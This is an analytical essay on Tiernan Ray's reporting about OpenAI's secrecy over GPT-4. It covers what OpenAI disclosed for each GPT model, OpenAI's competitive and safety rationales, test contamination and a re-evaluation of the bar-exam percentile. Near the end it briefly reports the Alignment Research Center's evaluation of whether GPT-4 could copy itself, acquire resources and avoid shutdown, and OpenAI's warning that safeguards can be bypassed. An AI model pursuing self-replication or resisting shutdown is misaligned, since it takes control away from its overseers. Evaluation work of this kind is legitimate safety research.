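# Tiernan Ray's reporting on GPT-4 and OpenAI's turn to secrecy

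## What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4 and what Ray reported

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The American company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, months after its chatbot ChatGPT made this kind of program famous. GPT-4 accepts images as well as text and answers in text. OpenAI published a 98-page technical report with it. In this field, a technical report is a developer's own description of a model, usually published without the outside review that a scientific journal would arrange. OpenAI had described how it built earlier GPT models in its papers on them, but it declined to do so for GPT-4 in this report.

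Tiernan Ray, who writes about AI for the technology news site ZDNET, reported the omission that week as a break with how AI researchers had published their work. He has covered technology and business since 1994, according to *About Tiernan Ray*, his own biographical page, and spent more than a decade as a columnist and blogger at the financial weekly Barron's. SmartPlanet lists him as a former technology editor there. His complaint concerns a handful of missing technical facts, and it is hard to judge without knowing what those facts are used for.

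### What a reader can work out from the missing details

A language model is a network of artificial neurons, which are simple units of calculation. Its architecture is how those neurons are arranged and connected. An engineer who knows the architecture can reason about how the model handles an input and where it is likely to struggle, and can try to build something similar. The parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the model's size. A reader who knows the size can estimate how much hardware the model needs to run. Size also helps readers judge whether an improvement came from a better method or just a bigger model.

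Training data is the material a model learns from. Someone who knows what is in it can see which languages and viewpoints dominate, check whether it included the questions on a test, and find out whose copyrighted work the developer used. Training compute is the total calculation used to train the model. Someone who knows that figure can roughly estimate the cost of training and, with details of the hardware, the electricity consumed.

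Size, data and compute are also linked by arithmetic. A common rule of thumb for models of this kind is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. OpenAI had published both figures for GPT-3, the 2020 model: 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. So anyone with two of the three quantities can estimate the third. Even then the architecture matters, because some designs use only part of the network for each token, and $N$ then counts only the part in use.

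OpenAI disclosed none of the three for GPT-4, so outsiders guessed at the model's size. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) based its estimate on a chart in OpenAI's report that relates compute to prediction error. It assumed that GPT-4 followed the scaling laws OpenAI had measured in 2020, and that errors in predicting computer code and ordinary language were comparable. It estimated on the order of 17 trillion parameters, which would have required about 28 trillion tokens, twenty times the largest training set anyone had then reported. The news site Semafor, citing people familiar with the company, reported 1 trillion parameters the same month. Thompson (2023) quotes Semafor's report in *GPT 4* but lists 1.76 trillion. The highest of these figures is seventeen times the lowest, and OpenAI's report gives readers no firm way to choose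 between them.

### The technical report of 14 March 2023

OpenAI announced in one sentence what it would withhold about GPT-4. Citing competition and the "safety implications" of large models, it left out the architecture (including model size), hardware, compute, dataset construction, and training method. The list ends with "or similar", so its limits are unclear. OpenAI did not say which reason applied to which item. A rival might learn a good deal from the training method, but the danger of publishing the number of tokens is less obvious.

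Two other sentences describe the model, but neither includes any figures. In the first, OpenAI called GPT-4 a "Transformer-style" model, trained to predict the next token using publicly available data and data licensed from other companies. The Transformer is a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most language models have used since. In the second sentence, OpenAI said it then adjusted the model using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training pushes it towards the kind they prefer.

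OpenAI also wrote that it was committed to independent auditing of its technologies. It planned to show further technical details to "additional third parties", who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It did not name these parties or give dates in that passage.

The rest of the 98 pages is mostly about how GPT-4 behaves. OpenAI reported the model's scores on standard benchmarks and on professional and academic exams, including the bar exam. It described a method for predicting a large model's performance from that of much smaller ones. It also included a system card, which covers the model's risks, OpenAI's safety tests and the safeguards it added. Some readers were pleased. On the day of release, the software developer Simon Willison (2023), in *Tuesday, 14th March 2023*, pointed his readers to the report for "much more detailed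 information about GPT-4". He singled out the appendices, which give examples of advanced prompting and of harmful answers before and after OpenAI tried to suppress them.

More than a year later, OpenAI still had not disclosed the basic numbers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), an entry in an index that scores AI developers on transparency, gave GPT-4 a zero for disclosure of its training data size. A number given to one significant figure, such as "4 trillion tokens", would have been enough. To justify the score, the entry quoted the same sentence from March 2023.

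### Ray's article

Ray began his main piece for ZDNET, *With GPT-4, OpenAI opts for secrecy versus disclosure* (2023), by saying that AI researchers commonly publish the technical details of their programs so that others in the field can understand and learn from them. With GPT-4, he wrote, that tradition "crossed a threshold". He then quoted OpenAI's sentence in full and explained two of its terms, architecture and size. He did not explain compute or dataset construction, which is a pity, since much of the criticism elsewhere that week was about the data.

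His strongest lines come next. Without the details GPT-4 is "a complete enigma", and the paper "in that sense discloses none of the research".

Whether Ray's claim is fair depends largely on the phrase "in that sense". If the research means the model's design and training, he is close to right, and he dealt with the exception himself by quoting the two descriptive sentences. He thought a casual observer would already have figured out everything in them. That is clearly true of the Transformer, which is the T in GPT, and anyone who had followed ChatGPT would have expected human feedback. But a casual observer could not have known that OpenAI had licensed some of its data. That disclosure, though very small, has some bearing on later arguments about copyright.

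If "the research" means everything that OpenAI studied and wrote up, then Ray's sentence is false. A method for forecasting a model's performance is a research result, and so are the findings of safety tests. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's successive models, credits the GPT-4 report with a good deal of useful information on capabilities, limitations and safety work, but says it lacks the details that outside researchers and auditors would need to recreate the model or check it rigorously. That describes the problem more exactly than Ray did. His article does not discuss the exam scores or the forecasting method and mentions the system card only in a quotation, although these topics take up most of the report.

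"Complete enigma" needs the same qualification, because Ray meant how the program was built. Anyone with access could observe its behaviour, and his article included a link suggesting that readers try GPT-4 through Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. This is black-box access, in which a user can send inputs and read outputs but cannot inspect the parameters or the training.

Ray compared GPT-4 with OpenAI's earlier releases. In his account, OpenAI withheld the source code of the first GPT in 2018, also restricted the finished program with GPT-2 in 2019, and offered GPT-3 only as a paid cloud service, but each time it described the model in enough detail for others to reason about it. With GPT-4 it withheld that description too, which Ray called "a new kind of omission". The comparison is the most useful part of the article because it distinguishes being able to copy a model from being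 able to understand it, and identifies the 2023 change as a limit on understanding. Xu and Mustafaraj's *Tracing the Evolution of Information Transparency for OpenAI's GPT Models* is among the later academic works that examine the same question at greater length.

Ray admired one part of the report, its credits. The front page lists no authors, but the report ends with three pages of credits to hundreds of contributors, followed by thanks to everyone else at the company, including the finance and legal teams and the executive assistants. Ray considered this a new step in acknowledging "the enormous resources" behind such a program. The credits cover only people, though, and the report omits how many chips they used and what the training cost.

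Ray was, if anything, too generous about the audits OpenAI promised. He saw a suggestion that OpenAI might disclose more at some unspecified time and was perhaps still committed to advancing science through transparency. But OpenAI had not promised to publish anything more. It had offered the details to advisers, whose advice would partly concern how much transparency was worth.

### The same week's coverage

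Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping company Nomic AI, raised the issue before Ray did, in a Twitter thread that he posted on the day of release and that spread widely. In *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, Schmidt (2023) attributed the thread's reach to his being among the first to pull out the paragraph on withholding. He was concerned about the training data. He argued that research had repeatedly shown that a model's data shapes what it produces, so people need to know its built-in biases before they can decide where not to use it, and that OpenAI had made this "impossible".

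An outsider can test a model's answers for bias without seeing its training data, so "impossible" is too strong. But testing this way is slower and leaves the source of the bias unknown. Schmidt's own example shows how knowing about the data helps. For GPT-2, OpenAI had collected web pages that Reddit users had voted up, and for GPT-3 it used that collection as a standard for filtering a much larger archive of the web. Schmidt thought Reddit votes were a poor measure of quality and pointed to awful material in an open recreation of the collection. He could criticize the choice of pages only because OpenAI had once disclosed how it made it.

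He also noticed that the report named no individual authors, and he liked this less than Ray did. The report looked like a scientific paper and even used a template from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but OpenAI published it on its own website and credited it to "a company, not people".

Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* had the fullest collection of expert criticism. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, said that as a scientist she found it hard to rely on results she could not verify or replicate. She also objected that OpenAI had not disclosed the emissions from training or how many hours human evaluators had worked. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thought the name "technical report" was misleading for a document with "no technical details". This is a blunter and less defensible version of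 Ray's point. William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, accepted that a company may want to stop competitors from copying its model, but asked how researchers were supposed to suggest fixes when the model went wrong.

On 15 March Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the secrecy was primarily a response to competition. Two days later, also in Fortune, Mollman's *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (2023) collected jokes about the company, including a suggestion from Walid Magdy of the Alan Turing Institute that it call itself "ClosedAI". Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI competed with OpenAI in image generation, offered to match the salary of any OpenAI employee who came to work on open projects. Mollman and Schmidt both raised another possible motive, that keeping a dataset secret makes it harder for copyright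 holders to sue. Nature's *GPT-4 is here* (2023) reported a more mixed reaction among scientists than these pieces suggest, with excitement about the model as well as frustration at the secrecy.

Ray's main article quoted no outside experts and did not discuss bias, energy use or copyright. It added a comparison between the GPT-4 release and OpenAI's earlier papers, which anyone can check. Vice called GPT-4 OpenAI's most secretive release so far but did not go through the earlier ones, and Mollman mostly judged the company against its founding promises of 2015. A month later, Boucher (2023) quoted Ray's article in a blog post, *Unduly concentrating power*, alongside OpenAI's charter, in which the company had pledged to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Boucher considered withholding even a technical explanation for competitive reasons a plain example of such concentration.

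Ray also wrote little about safety assessment. He reported that OpenAI cited safety as a reason for its silence, and that it had cited fear of misuse as a reason for restricting earlier models. He did not ask whether anyone outside the company could judge GPT-4's risks without the withheld details.

He came nearer to that question in a companion piece, *ChatGPT's success could prompt a damaging swing to secrecy in AI* (2023), which reported a talk by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. Bengio expected market pressure to push companies towards secrecy, which he called "bad for ethical reasons" and bad for progress, because ideas would take longer to spread. He also passed on a worry that companies rushing to compete with ChatGPT might be less careful about what they released. But Bengio spoke the week before GPT-4 came out,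 in response to a question about the commercial potential of ChatGPT and Bing. Ray connected his warning to the new report. Ray took up the risks directly that October in *There's big risk in not knowing what OpenAI is building* (2023), which discussed a paper by Emanuele La Malfa of the University of Oxford and colleagues. By then he was calling the secrecy "a major ethical issue for the tech industry".

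## Whether GPT-4 broke with earlier practice, and OpenAI's reasons

Ray's complaint about GPT-4 rests largely on a historical claim, that OpenAI stopped publishing something it and the rest of the field had always published. He overstated how old the field's habit was and made mistakes about OpenAI's first two GPT models. Correcting those mistakes makes the change in 2023 look bigger.

### What OpenAI published with each model

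OpenAI released both code and weights for GPT-1, though Ray wrote that it offered no source code. OpenAI's announcement of 11 June 2018, *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning*, linked to the code. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, had taken a month on eight graphics processors, and OpenAI wrote that it was releasing the model so that others would not have to repeat it. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the repository as "Code and model for the paper", with the same date and a licence that allows reuse.

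Ray has a partial excuse. SourceForge's *finetune-transformer-lm* describes the repository as a minimal implementation focused on fine-tuning, the cheaper second stage in which developers adapt a trained model to a particular task. The code was not designed to repeat the month of pre-training, but people who could download the finished weights had little need to repeat it.

The GPT-1 paper is also a good example of what a detailed description lets a reader do. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, gave the number of layers (12), the width of the network (768 numbers for each token), the vocabulary (about 40,000 word pieces), the learning rate, the batch size and the name of the dataset. They did not state the parameter count, but it follows from the dimensions. A layer of this design has about $12d^2$ parameters, where $d$ is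 the width. The model also stores $d$ numbers for each word piece and for each of the 512 positions in its input:

$$N \approx 12 \times 12 \times 768^2 + (40{,}000 + 512) \times 768 \approx 116 \text{ million}$$

OpenAI also published the training compute, about $8.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations. Putting that and the parameter count into $C \approx 6ND$ gives roughly 120 billion tokens. Radford and colleagues went through their data 100 times, so one pass was about 1.2 billion tokens. OpenAI put the text at about 5 gigabytes, or about four characters per token, which is normal for English. A reader can therefore confirm in a few minutes that the published numbers are consistent, but nobody outside OpenAI could do the same for GPT-4.

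In his account of GPT-2, Ray quoted OpenAI's February 2019 sentence about not releasing the trained model because of "malicious applications", but left out the next one. In that sentence of *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was releasing a much smaller version instead. It published code for generating text with that version, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights. It described the full model as having 1.5 billion parameters and the data as 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI called the arrangement an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

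In May 2019 OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, shared the two larger versions with partners in AI and security research, and published a sample of the training data. Nine months after first announcing GPT-2, OpenAI finished the series by releasing the full model with code and weights, as described in its *GPT-2 1.5B release*. The repository's description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *gpt-2*, begins "Code and models from the paper". Ray mentioned none of this in 2023, and his readers would have concluded that the full GPT-2 never came out. In *ChatGPT's success could prompt a damaging swing to secrecy in AI* he again wrote that OpenAI had not made the sources of its GPT programs readily available.

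Ray was right about GPT-3. OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access through an API, but Xu and Mustafaraj, who compared the company's documents on all four GPT models, found extensive detail in the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI reported the settings and computing resources for versions of several sizes, showed how it phrased the test questions, and released new test datasets it had designed.

OpenAI's record over the four models looks like this:

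| Model | Architecture | Parameter count | Data description | Code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | Yes | Not stated, but calculable | Yes | Yes, for fine-tuning | Yes |
| GPT-2 (2019) | Yes | Yes, 1.5 billion | Yes, and later a sample | Yes, for running the model; training code withheld at launch | Small version at launch, full version nine months later |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Yes | Yes, 175 billion | Yes | No | No |
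| GPT-4 (2023) | "Transformer-style" only | No | One clause | Only a tool for running tests | No |

OpenAI became more secretive in two large steps. In 2020 it stopped releasing its newest models, and in 2023 it also stopped describing them. Ray instead described a steady retreat in which OpenAI withheld one more thing each time. Correcting this strengthens his conclusion about GPT-4, because OpenAI had started from a more open position than he thought. But his account, in which OpenAI withheld things from the start, obscures the fact that GPT-3 was the more serious loss for researchers who wanted to examine a model's parameters.

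OpenAI also became more forthcoming about its models' limitations and safety. Xu and Mustafaraj found its early remarks on limitations brief and scattered. The GPT-3 paper had a section of about a page and a half on them, and by GPT-4 OpenAI was devoting 17 pages to safety challenges. They acknowledge that their ratings are subjective, and they left out the models between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which makes it harder to date OpenAI's turn to secrecy. Before GPT-4, The Conversation's *Everyone's having a field day with ChatGPT* had already complained that ChatGPT relied on methods missing from the scientific literature. The complaint was only partly fair, since OpenAI never published a paper on ChatGPT itself but had published one on training with human feedback in 2022.

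### How old the norm was

In Ray's reporting, Yoshua Bengio argued for publishing because AI labs build on other people's code and on ideas from papers written all over the world. Patents exist, Bengio said, but "the actual meat" is in the papers. A company that stops publishing can still read and benefit from everyone else's work without contributing, but if enough companies do this, there is less research to read. Bengio expected academics to keep sharing because that is how their profession works. He was unsure about industry, given the "gold rush" he saw coming after ChatGPT.

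Ray also attributed to Bengio the view that secrecy can hide harms from the public. The view is reasonable, but the quotation Ray gave for it is instead about companies that "move too quickly and break things" and the backlash this might bring on the whole industry. VentureBeat, covering the same talk, reported both the warning about secrecy and the worry about risk-taking but did not connect them. It also reported Bengio's remedy, which Ray left out. Bengio wanted regulation so that companies willing to take risks with the public's well-being would not profit from it. If he was right that the market rewards such risks, an appeal to scientific custom would hardly be enough.

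Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, had made a similar observation on 17 February 2023, almost a month before GPT-4. In a tweet that Ray quoted, LeCun credited Meta's research lab with a key role in making AI research open. Others followed, he wrote, "At least for a while", but OpenAI, DeepMind and perhaps Google were now publishing considerably less. LeCun was praising his employer and criticizing its competitors, but his timing is evidence that people in the field could see the change coming before OpenAI released its report.

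Neither man described openness as a permanent feature of AI research. Bengio said that corporate research used to be "much more secretive", and that researchers who moved from universities into companies had brought a culture of sharing with them. Ray reported this in March, but in May, when Google withheld the architecture of its PaLM 2 model, his article *Google follows OpenAI in saying almost nothing about its new PaLM 2* (2023) called the decision a pivot from "the entire history of AI publishing". The article's main example of that tradition was Google's Transformer paper, published six years earlier.

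The May article also uses the phrase "decades of open publishing". That may be fair to university research, but for companies the open period was recent and fairly short. Ray's March wording, that OpenAI had broken with "the habits of most researchers in AI", is easier to defend. The shorter history also makes Bengio's explanation more convincing. Companies took up academic habits when there was less money in language models, and it isn't surprising that some dropped them once there was a great deal.

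### Sutskever's defence

OpenAI's 2018 charter, which the company quoted when it announced GPT-2, had predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". That sentence does not mention competition, but five years later Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the GPT-1 paper, put competition first among its reasons for publishing less.

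Sutskever gave his fullest explanation to The Verge the day after the release. Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, reported that Sutskever considered both of the company's reasons, competition and safety, "self evident". Sutskever said that GPT-4 had taken nearly everyone at OpenAI a very long time to develop, and that many companies wanted to do the same thing. He saw the secrecy as a sign that the field was maturing. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason", but he expected it to become one because it would at some point be quite easy to do a great deal of harm with such models. He also put competition first when he spoke to Fortune. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, reported that Sutskever mentioned safety as a reason to limit information about more capable models in the future.

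Vincent also asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research. "Flat out, we were wrong", Sutskever replied. He argued that if AI will eventually become extremely powerful, as OpenAI believes, then open-sourcing it is a bad idea, and he predicted that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years.

This is a serious argument against releasing weights, because once a developer has published them, anyone can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back. But OpenAI had already stopped releasing the weights of its newest models in 2020, and Ray complained in 2023 that it had stopped describing the models. With GPT-3, OpenAI kept the model on its own servers and still published its size, design and data sources. Of the reasons Sutskever gave, only the commercial ones explain why OpenAI no longer accepted that compromise.

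Sutskever conceded to critics that there was "merit" in the idea that open models help people develop safeguards, since more people would study them, and OpenAI had given some academic and research institutions access for that purpose. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI's reasons were good but that she saw valid concerns about the centralisation of power. She thought that individual companies should not be making these decisions, and that independent third parties should have more of a role in judging a model's risks and whether to release it.

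### Copyright as a possible motive

Schmidt suggested fear of copyright suits as another reason for OpenAI's silence about its data. Artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing makers of image generators over the pictures in their training data.

His suggestion is an inference from who benefits, and he cited no document or source inside the company. When Vincent asked Sutskever the question, Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for pretty much the same reason as the number of parameters. Sutskever did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data contained no pirated material. His silence is weak evidence, since a careful company might refuse to answer even if its data were clean.

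The GPT-1 paper makes the suggestion of a copyright motive more plausible. In 2018, Radford and colleagues named their training set as BooksCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books, so worried authors knew where to start looking for their work. By 2023, a disclosure like that could have led to expensive lawsuits. However, the copyright motive explains only OpenAI's silence about data. A parameter count would not help an author bring a copyright claim, so OpenAI must have had another reason for withholding it, and Sutskever said that reason was competition.

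### What the safety reason covers

The safety argument for secrecy is strongest for the training method and for any details of the architecture and data preparation that a competent team could not guess. These details could help someone else build a model as capable as GPT-4 without OpenAI's safeguards. Xu and Mustafaraj also mention that malicious users can exploit openness to find a model's weak points. This danger might apply to disclosing how OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse requests.

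The argument is much weaker for size, hardware and total compute. A rival could use these numbers to estimate roughly what an attempt would cost, but not to learn how to make it succeed. It is even harder to think of a way someone could misuse figures on electricity costs.

There is a better argument for withholding the numbers, though Sutskever didn't make it in either interview. A competitor who knows how much compute GPT-4 needed knows how many chips to order, and a faster race may leave every company less time for safety work. OpenAI did list the acceleration of AI development among its safety challenges. But it had both safety and commercial reasons to withhold the numbers, and an outsider cannot tell which decided it. OpenAI also sold access to GPT-4 from the day it announced the model. Bengio worried that companies like Google and Microsoft felt compelled to join the race after ChatGPT,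 which was a product released without a paper.

Some of OpenAI's choices suggest that commercial interest decided much of what it disclosed. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the general formula OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's prediction error, $L(C) = aC^b + c$, where $L$ is the error and $C$ the compute, along with a graph of the result. But it omits the fitted values of $a$, $b$ and $c$, and scales the compute axis so that GPT-4 sits at 1. Readers can therefore see how error falls as compute grows, which is the scientifically interesting part, but cannot tell how much compute OpenAI used.

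OpenAI's staff also spoke fairly openly to Fortune about the training method. They told Kahn that GPT-4 was larger than its predecessor, that OpenAI had fine-tuned it for about six months, that some of the feedback came from ChatGPT's users, and that GPT-4 itself had generated conversations for its own further training. These details are not enough to reproduce the training, but they show that OpenAI could have said more in the report without alarming its own researchers.

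OpenAI had made a much more careful argument from safety in 2019. For GPT-2, it named the misuses it feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation and phishing, and worked with outsiders to investigate. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's text. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next size down 6.72, and OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release the full version. A centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI released the full version after finding "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while admitting that it could not know of every threat. With GPT-4, it set no date for reconsidering what it withheld and did not link any omission to a particular harm.

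In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, one of its main competitors and the developer of the Claude models, announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. The danger in this case is specific, because an attacker could use such methods against systems that people rely on now, and the owners of those systems need time to replace them.

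The companies also told the public to move to newer standards that do not share the weaknesses, and they set the first half of 2027 as the target for their own systems. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quoted Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, who confirmed that his company had been briefed and could not yet give all the details. So at least some of those who had to act knew more than the public. In 2023 OpenAI had offered further details only to advisers it did not name.

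Anthropic had published more about a less dangerous discovery that July than it did in December. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two new attacks in detail, one on a proposed digital signature scheme and the other on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

Even the December statement announces more secrecy than its reasons clearly require. Anthropic and OpenAI are also withholding the exact timelines of their discoveries. It is not obvious how an attacker would use a date, but a rival lab might want the dates to learn how quickly the two companies' unreleased models are improving.

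## What outsiders could and could not check about GPT-4

OpenAI made many claims about GPT-4 in March 2023, and outsiders could test some of them far more easily than others. Anyone with access could give the model a set of programming problems and count how many it solved, but nobody outside OpenAI could look up whether those problems had been in the training data. How much the secrecy mattered therefore depends on what a sceptic would have needed to test each claim.

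### Contaminated tests

Most of OpenAI's claims about GPT-4's ability are test scores, which can mislead if the training data contained the questions or close copies of them, because the scores then partly measure memory. Researchers call this data contamination. La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Models-as-a-Service*, point out that many standard test sets are on public websites with their answers, so developers can easily pick them up when collecting web text. They cite a paper reporting that GPT-4 excelled on MIT exams. Its authors later withdrew it, and other researchers suspected contamination, along with several other problems.

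OpenAI explained how it checked for contamination. For each question, it took three random stretches of 50 characters, ignoring spaces and symbols, and counted the question as contaminated if any of them appeared in the training text. It then rescored each exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two results. It found no matches for the bar exam, but 39% of the questions on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, were contaminated. Removing them raised GPT-4's score from 163 to 169, so memory probably wasn't helping much, although the remaining questions may just have been easier. Both essay questions on the GRE, a graduate admission test, were contaminated, so there was no score without contaminated questions to compare.

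This check can fairly easily miss a copied question. Fifty characters without spaces is about ten words, so it could miss a copy with one word in every ten changed. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences could hide a match, and that it had not checked the data from human feedback, which it thought too small to matter. It also disclosed that parts of one large benchmark had got into the training data by accident, and left that benchmark out of its results. OpenAI deserves credit for these admissions, but Ray's complaint about secrecy is clearly right here, because no outsider could run a better check without the training data.

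Publishing the weights would not have solved this problem. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a study that trained Meta's downloadable Llama models on bar exam questions, offers no guarantee about what was in those models' original training data. Researchers can write new questions instead, but this is slow, and a question may no longer be new after its first use. La Malfa and colleagues describe "user contamination", in which a company trains its next model on what users typed into the last one, including test questions. They propose a registry where researchers could check whether particular test questions were in a model's training data while the company kept most of the data secret.

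### The bar exam

GPT-4's best-known score was on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. OpenAI reported 298 points out of 400, "around the top 10% of test takers", while its previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10%. The legal technology company Casetext and Stanford's CodeX centre ran the exam for OpenAI. Half the points come from multiple-choice questions and half from essays.

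Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to trace OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored in the "top 10%" on the bar exam. OpenAI had given sources for its percentiles on other exams but not for this one, and the organisation that writes the bar exam does not publish percentiles. The most likely source Martínez found was a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. Most people who take the February exam have already failed in July, and repeat takers score much lower than first-timers. On the Illinois chart for July, GPT-4's score falls at about the 68th percentile.

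The July group also includes repeat takers, so Martínez estimated the distribution for first-timers alone. He assumed that their scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 287.6 from official data. To find the spread, he used the fact that a passing score and a pass rate together determine the standard deviation:

$$\sigma = \frac{x - \mu}{z}$$

Here $x$ is the passing score, $\mu$ the mean, and $z$ the number of standard deviations from the mean that corresponds to the share of people who failed. Martínez used New York's pass rate. His results put 31% of first-timers below 270, the most common passing score, which implies a standard deviation of about 35.5. GPT-4's 298 is then 0.29 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly the 62nd percentile. To compare GPT-4 only with people who passed, one removes the 31% who scored below 270:

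$$\frac{0.615 - 0.31}{1 - 0.31} \approx 0.44$$

This is close to the 45th percentile in Martínez's results. His abstract gives the 48th, but his table lists that figure for a score of 300.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
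| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez, who thought the fairest comparison was with first-time takers, or with people who passed if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer. OpenAI had written "test takers", so the 62nd or 68th percentile properly corrects its claim. The 45th better corrects the headlines about GPT-4 beating most lawyers.

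Martínez also checked the score by putting the multiple-choice questions to GPT-4 in 50 runs. It got 75.6% right on average, compared with the 75.7% that the original testers found. Changing the prompt made a larger difference than either he or they had seen in those runs. GPT-4 got 70.9% with a bare instruction to answer the question and 79.5% with worked examples and a tailored prompt. Among first-time test takers, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles on this half of the exam.

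He was less satisfied with the essay marks. The original testers had compared GPT-4's essays with good answers published by the state of Maryland, but they had neither the official marking guide nor the training that bar examiners receive. If the essays deserved nine points fewer, their score would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile among first-timers. GPT-4 would still have passed comfortably, since its total score was 28 points above the usual threshold.

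None of this work required knowing GPT-4's architecture, size or training method. Martínez needed the exam questions, access to the model, the scoring method and figures on who takes the exam. He cited Ray's article on OpenAI's secrecy as evidence of growing concern about transparency, but in this case OpenAI had left out only the source of a percentile. It had not listed that among the things it would withhold, and it's hard to see how a competitor could have used it. The omission still did lasting damage, as *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, published in 2026, repeats the top-10% figure.

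### Predicting GPT-4's performance

Outsiders had a harder time checking OpenAI's claim that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance. OpenAI trained a series of smaller models by the same method, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the formula $L(C) = aC^b + c$ to their prediction errors. The exponent $b$ is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute, $C$, grows, and $c$ is the error that would remain no matter how much compute was used. OpenAI measured the errors on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It wrote that it made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results, and that the prediction was very accurate.

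OpenAI made a similar prediction for HumanEval, a public set of programming problems, this time using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its graph shows only the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very close. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

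Both graphs give compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. If $C_4$ is GPT-4's compute and $x = C/C_4$ is a model's share of it, the formula for prediction error becomes

$$L = (aC_4^{\,b})\,x^b + c$$

A reader can estimate $b$, $c$ and the whole quantity in brackets from the plotted points, but cannot determine $a$ and $C_4$ separately. If GPT-4 had used ten times as much compute, a different value of $a$ would produce exactly the same graph. The outside estimate of 17 trillion parameters therefore had to rely on constants from OpenAI's 2020 research.

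A sceptic who only wanted to know whether the forecasting worked would not need $C_4$, though. It matters more whether OpenAI made the predictions beforehand. OpenAI wrote that it had "registered" its programming predictions before training finished, but it did not point readers to a public record of them. It could have deposited the predicted scores with an independent body while keeping the model's design secret.

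### Safety tests and the system card

Readers could learn much more about GPT-4's dangers than about its design. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes about a dozen kinds of risk, including false information, cyberattacks and weapons. More than 50 outside experts helped look for them, beginning in August 2022. The card compares an early version of GPT-4 that had few safeguards with the launch version, which OpenAI had trained further to refuse harmful requests.

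Ray covered the card two days after GPT-4's release, in *GPT-4: A new capacity for offering illicit advice and displaying 'risky emergent behaviors'* (2023). He described the outside experts and the two versions, and reported OpenAI's warning that users could still get around the safeguards. He also wrote about preliminary tests by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. The Center tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and found it ineffective at these tasks.

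But the Center had not tested the model that OpenAI released. OpenAI had given it several earlier versions, which it could not fine-tune. The final version could handle longer inputs and solve some problems better, and both improvements are relevant to the abilities the Center was testing. OpenAI wrote that the Center would need to test the final model, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could make a "reliable judgement" about these abilities in the released model.

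Ray quoted this admission only as a sign that testing was unfinished, and did not point out that OpenAI was already selling the model. I think this was the biggest missed opportunity in his coverage that week, because it supports his complaint about secrecy better than the missing parameter count does.

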